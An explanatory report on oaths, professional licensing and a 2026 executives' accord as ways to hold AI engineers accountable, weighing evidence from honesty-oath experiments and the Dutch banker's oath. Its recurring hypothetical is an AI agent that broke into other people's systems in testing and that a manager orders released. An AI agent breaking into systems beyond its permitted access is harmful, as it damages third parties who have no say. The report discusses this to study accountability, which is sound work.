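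An oath in an AI practitioner's employment contract gives her written grounds to object if her manager orders her to release an agent that would break into other people's systems. She can tell the company's lawyers that her manager is ordering her to breach the company's own terms. If the company dismisses her anyway, she may have a claim, depending on the wording. But the company wrote the terms, will interpret them first and can usually change them. It is also the only party that can discipline her if she releases the agent as ordered. The people whose systems the agent breaks into cannot invoke the oath. The Dutch banker's oath avoids part of this problem by leaving discipline to an outside body.

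With licensing, the manager would have less to gain by insisting. If the profession's standards forbid releasing an agent that has failed such a test, the engineer would commit malpractice by obeying. She could lose her licence, and the victims could sue her. The company would be exposed too, especially if it paid for her malpractice insurance, as Sharma expects. Replacing her would not help, because the next engineer would also need a licence and face the same rule. Sharma compares this to a hospital, which cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if their care would suffer. In *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, she told Gosier (2026) that engineers could "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign".

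A licence would protect her only indirectly, since the company could still dismiss her. The protection also depends on a clear standard. If experts disagree about whether two break-ins in testing should block the release, the rule that protects minority opinions also protects a colleague who is willing to approve it. And if someone else has the final say, as in the walkway case, her licence gives her less power to stop the release. A licence would help her most against an order that nearly everyone in the field already considers wrong.

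### Objections to licensing

Sharma often hears that the technology industry is too libertarian to accept licences. In the Fordham University interview, she replies that doctors did not want them either. She says they lobbied against licensing until patients began to sue them in large numbers, and then lobbied for it. She expects the AI industry to change its position in the same way after enough harm.

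Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and a warning to investors from Anthropic about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But as long as plaintiffs sue companies rather than individual engineers, AI engineers will not have the personal reason that nineteenth-century doctors had to want a professional standard.

Other critics think the field is too young. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has suggested treating software developers as professionals, but he doubts that AI engineers should be treated the same way, because they have no agreed standards. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is a reason to form a profession, which would help it mature, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. She also says that AI standards already exist, though she calls them "threadbare" compared with psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which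 took six years to write.

Choi seems to have more reason for doubt than she allows. Courts defer to professional custom in malpractice cases, and she cites a finding that only a third of developers know how to test AI systems properly. If poor testing is the custom, the law would protect people who test poorly, at least until the profession wrote stricter standards. The effect of malpractice law therefore depends heavily on who writes those standards.

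Licensing boards have a reputation for serving their own members. Sharma calls this a "very valid concern" and the biggest criticism of her proposal. Members can set low standards, fail to enforce them, or keep newcomers out. American cosmetologists, for instance, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma would fill half the board with people who do not practise AI engineering, fund it well and publish its disciplinary work. She would also let a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards. Seats for the public would partly meet Eubanks's request.

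These safeguards are sensible, but they rely on the government to create the board, appoint its outside members and fund it. Sharma proposed licences partly because she thinks government is too open to industry influence, and the industry would presumably lobby over these appointments too. Officials would still have less to do under her scheme than under direct regulation, because they would not have to write the technical rules.

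Licensing also requires deciding who counts as an AI engineer, the problem of professional identity that Mannell and colleagues raised. Sharma would include people who train models for commercial products and exclude academic researchers and open-source contributors. She leaves it to the board to decide whether compiling data or testing models requires a licence, and expects different tiers to develop, as they did for nurses and dental hygienists. The open-source exemption is awkward because the public can download and use an open model without buying anything. One of her examples is a profession that forbids its members to release highly capable models openly, but under her scheme an unlicensed volunteer could apparently still release one.

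Licensing also raises a worry about foreign competition. Sharma told her Fordham University interviewer that licences would not chill innovation, since research would remain free and only products would face limits. She was content for fewer products to reach the market. But an American licence would not bind engineers in other countries, and her answer does not address this. When Gosier asked her in October 2026 about slowing AI development, she said that the United States would not slow down unless its competitors did, and that China was producing comparably powerful models. She did not apply this to licensing, but if licences delayed American releases, companies would surely make the same argument against licensing.

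Sharma wrote in her article that licensing could take years. In October she told Gosier that it was "not a quick fix", and that engineers first needed a setting where they could meet freely and share what they knew.

### A promise by the executives

A week before that interview appeared, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, who direct the work of engineers, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), names the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

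The accord has four points. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will ensure that they do not hack into other systems. This covers training and deployment, and areas such as biological and chemical threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. An internal team will check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor will assess them, and a board committee will review the reports.

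The accord answers O'Neil's objection better than any practitioner's oath, because the signatories control the companies. Compliance is also easier to check, since it involves whether a company has an outside auditor. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the signatories announced no means of enforcing it, so in that respect it is like a bare oath. Trump did say that he would name someone to oversee it and that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

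Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, so they may not have had to change much. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

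The engineer with the unsafe agent could quote the accord to her manager, and it would probably carry more weight than her own oath because her chief executive had signed it. But none of the four points gives her a right to refuse, and if she appealed to someone above her manager, the same chief executive could decide what the accord meant.

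## Whether oaths and codes change conduct

Supporters of an AI oath assume that people act differently after making a promise. The study closest to AI work tested a code of ethics on software developers, who did not have to swear to it. The best evidence on promises comes from experiments on honesty and from Dutch banks, whose employees are legally required to take an oath.

### Reading a code of ethics

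McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions developers had posted online, and for each could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure.

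Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced their emissions only during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write software that evades a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about notorious cases might work better than a code. That is plausible, but students who follow the news may also be more careful in general.

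The experiment provides little evidence about oaths, because nobody in it promised anything. It is also a narrow test of codes. The control group had heard that the company valued ethics, so the comparison measures only what the ACM's text adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work.

The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect. In a dilemma about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students with the code chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 without it, but this gap of almost 17 percentage points was not statistically significant. In the announcement by NC State University (2018), Murphy-Hill said that the team had been "unable to find any effect", which is a weaker claim than saying the code has no effect. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer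 unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

### Swearing to be honest

Promises have worked better in experiments. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025), 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in an online task and then declared their income, on which they owed 35 percent tax. They could under-report it without penalty. Most first made one of 21 honesty oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected, while a control group made none.

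Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no detectable effect. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) reports that the share of tax lost was 11.6 percent with the best oath, compared with 21 percent in the control group. That 9.4-point gap is slightly larger than the 8.5 points in the paper's abstract, but on either figure the oath prevented a good deal of cheating at almost no cost.

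The most effective oath had people promise to be honest when they reported their income from the task. Oaths also worked when they stated that a report is either honest or it isn't, or when they named a specific harm from cheating, such as less money for the Red Cross. Oaths about the swearer's character ("I am an honest person") or the general value of honesty did not work, and neither did reminders of the guilt a cheat would feel. Zickfeld and colleagues think that specific wording makes it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves.

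The way people made the promise mattered less. Typing out the text worked better than ticking a box, but only for the most effective oath and one other. Oaths were slightly more effective when people made them just before declaring their income.

Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer. This is a concern for anyone drafting an oath for AI practitioners, because the existing texts rest on their writers' judgement. Etzioni's promise to avoid over-optimism and the Oxford Oath's "worthy motivations" resemble the wordings that failed, while Eubanks's promise not to keep data "just because I can" is closer to those that succeeded.

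But the tax game lasted only minutes, so it cannot show whether an oath would still affect an AI practitioner's conduct long after it was taken. The players knew exactly what an honest answer was and had to give it moments after promising to, and nobody pressed them to lie. An AI practitioner would take an oath at graduation or on joining a company, then spend years interpreting duties such as reducing harm, often for a manager who wants the product released.

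The result applies better to a promise about a single decision. Before a release, for instance, an engineer could sign a statement that she has reported every failed safety test. Signing might still become routine. British taxpayers already tick a box to confirm that their return is honest, yet Young puts the annual cost of tax evasion in Britain at about £5 billion.

### When other people know about the promise

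A laboratory game with 607 participants comes closer to a conflict of interest at work. In *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023), a financial adviser looked at three cards and told an investor how many had a star. More stars meant the investment was more likely to pay off. The adviser earned money whenever the investor invested, whether or not the investment succeeded, and so had a reason to exaggerate.

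Only about 10 percent of advisers were fully truthful without an oath. The figure rose to about 40 percent when advisers swore to tell the truth but investors did not know about the oath, and to about 75 percent when investors knew. The share of advisers who told at least some lies that investors could not detect also fell, from 87 percent without an oath to 23 percent after an oath that everyone knew about.

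These results support Drake's hope that people who have made the same promise will hold each other to it. They also suggest that an oath can work even if it isn't voluntary, because the advisers had no choice about swearing. But the advisers had no employer and lost only some money by telling the truth, so the results may not hold for an engineer who could lose her job for refusing an order.

Kingsuwankul and colleagues also tested whether an oath makes people more trusting. Investors who knew about the oath but met mostly dishonest advisers behaved much like investors who had never heard of one. They judged the advisers by experience, so an AI oath would probably do little for public trust unless conduct improved too.

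### How the Dutch banker's oath works

The Dutch bankers' oath is much closer to an AI oath. After the financial crisis, public trust in the Netherlands' financial sector fell from 53 percent in 2009 to 26 percent in 2014, according to survey figures in *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, University of Groningen, 2024). The law required an oath from senior executives in 2013 and extended it to all bank employees in 2015. They promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre, to keep confidences and to act openly, "knowing my responsibility to society". Its text is broad, like that of most AI oaths, and people swear it once and then work under it for years.

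Unlike most AI oaths, the Dutch banker's oath carries penalties. Since April 2015, anyone has been able to report a bank employee to an independent foundation. Its director investigates and can dismiss the report, agree a settlement or take the case to a disciplinary committee. *Tussen eed en tucht* (2021), a report from the Dutch banking association (NVB), lists the penalties the committee can impose: a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine of up to €25,000, or a ban from banking for up to three years. The names of those punished stay for three years in a register that other banks can consult.

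By the end of 2023 the foundation had received 1,296 reports and the committee had issued 214 rulings, in a workforce of about 69,000. One series of 76 rulings dealt with employees who had copied customers' signatures. Herregodts and colleagues counted 141 other published rulings, slightly more than the foundation's annual reports imply. The committee upheld the complaint in 131 of them and imposed 101 bans, 12 of them wholly or partly suspended. In 42 of the 141 cases, an employee was accused of looking at customers' accounts without a business reason.

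| Stage, 2015–2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from banks | 391 |
| Reports from customers and others | 905 |
| Investigations the director began himself | 35 |
| Settlements | 54 |
| Rulings by the disciplinary committee | 214 |
| Rulings on appeal | 13 |

The process is slow. Cases that ended in a committee ruling in 2023 had taken 618 days on average. Laaper and Busch also raise legal doubts about the committee's independence and about whether accused employees have a right to a fair trial.

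### Whom the discipline reaches

An outside body judges these cases, but the banks largely decide which ones it hears. Although customers and other outsiders made most of the reports, 95 percent of the reports that led to a complaint before the committee came from banks. Many customers' reports were about disputes with the bank itself, which the foundation cannot settle. Banks also differ greatly in how much they report. One of the four largest had made 215 reports and another only five.

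In 114 of the 141 rulings, the employee no longer worked at the bank where the misconduct occurred. Often the bank had already dismissed the person and used the report to keep them out of other banks. Such exclusion is useful and resembles the loss of a licence under Sharma's plan. But a bank would dismiss an employee for stealing from customers even without an oath.

The committee's chair told Herregodts and colleagues that the system was meant to examine how bankers weigh the customer's interests against the bank's, but that the committee almost never receives such cases. When it does, junior employees have a strong defence, because the committee does not normally blame them for following bank policy. A system like this would offer little support to an AI engineer whose manager orders an unsafe release. If she obeyed, her company would have no reason to report her, and if someone else did,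 she could answer that she had followed company policy.

In one case, the appeals committee reprimanded a bank's chief executive and two members of its supervisory board over a proposal for the chief executive's pay. The case was about whether they had made the moral judgement that the oath requires. People at one bank complained that the three had followed their bank's policy and broken only a moral norm, which they thought the system was not meant to enforce. But enforcing moral norms seems to be the purpose of an oath. The ruling is the best evidence that a tribunal can enforce a vague promise against powerful people, though such rulings are rare.

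The foundation's director thinks it is worth considering whether the system should also cover banks as organisations. In the larger cases, he said, many things go wrong at once and nobody can point to a single person responsible. O'Neil made much the same objection to an oath for data scientists.

### Separating the promise from the penalty

Bank staff have mixed opinions of the oath and its disciplinary system. In 2016, when the system was about a year old, DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* reported a study in which two thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it. Herregodts and colleagues later surveyed 763 employees at eight banks, in departments the banks had chosen. Sixty-five percent thought the disciplinary system helped people act with integrity, but only 36 percent thought it prevented incidents. Almost three quarters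 did not know the disciplinary committee's rulings, which limits how much those rulings can deter misconduct.

*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022) measured conduct instead. Between August 2019 and March 2020, the researchers sent trained actors to 201 bank branches. Each posed as a customer who wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car but had €12,000 in savings. Under a Dutch consumer institute's guidelines, those savings were enough to buy the car and keep an adequate reserve, so a loan mainly benefited the bank.

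In ordinary visits, 46.3 percent of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. When the customer first mentioned the banker's oath and asked what it was for, 29.9 percent did. When the customer instead asked how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath, 35.8 percent did, but this drop from ordinary visits was too small to rule out chance.

The oath was compulsory for all of these advisers and a breach could lead to a ban, yet nearly half put the bank first until someone reminded them of their promise. The study supports Fry's view that ethics has to stay at the front of people's minds, but it also suggests that an oath sworn years ago does not keep it there. The study does not show that the promise alone changed the advice, because, as Kingsuwankul and colleagues point out, an adviser may have worried that a customer who knew about the oath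 was more likely to file a complaint.

To separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the penalty, researchers would need to compare people who swear the same oath with and without a penalty. They could do this in the Netherlands, where staff at banks, insurers and pension funds all swear an oath but the law subjects only bank staff to individual discipline. Weitzel and Kirchler visited only banks, so they could not make this comparison. Changes over time are less informative, because discipline began only three months after the oath was extended to bank staff generally, and the government was tightening banking supervision in the same years.

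An integrity pledge that the Netherlands introduced for qualified accountants provides some evidence from outside banking. Kingsuwankul and colleagues summarise a study of the pledge by Heese and others. Companies whose chief financial officers took the pledge then made less use of discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better, than companies whose chief financial officers were not subject to it. The study measured conduct at work, where the effect of a promise had time to fade. But a chief financial officer has a large say in how a company presents its accounts, and few AI engineers have as much control over what their company releases.
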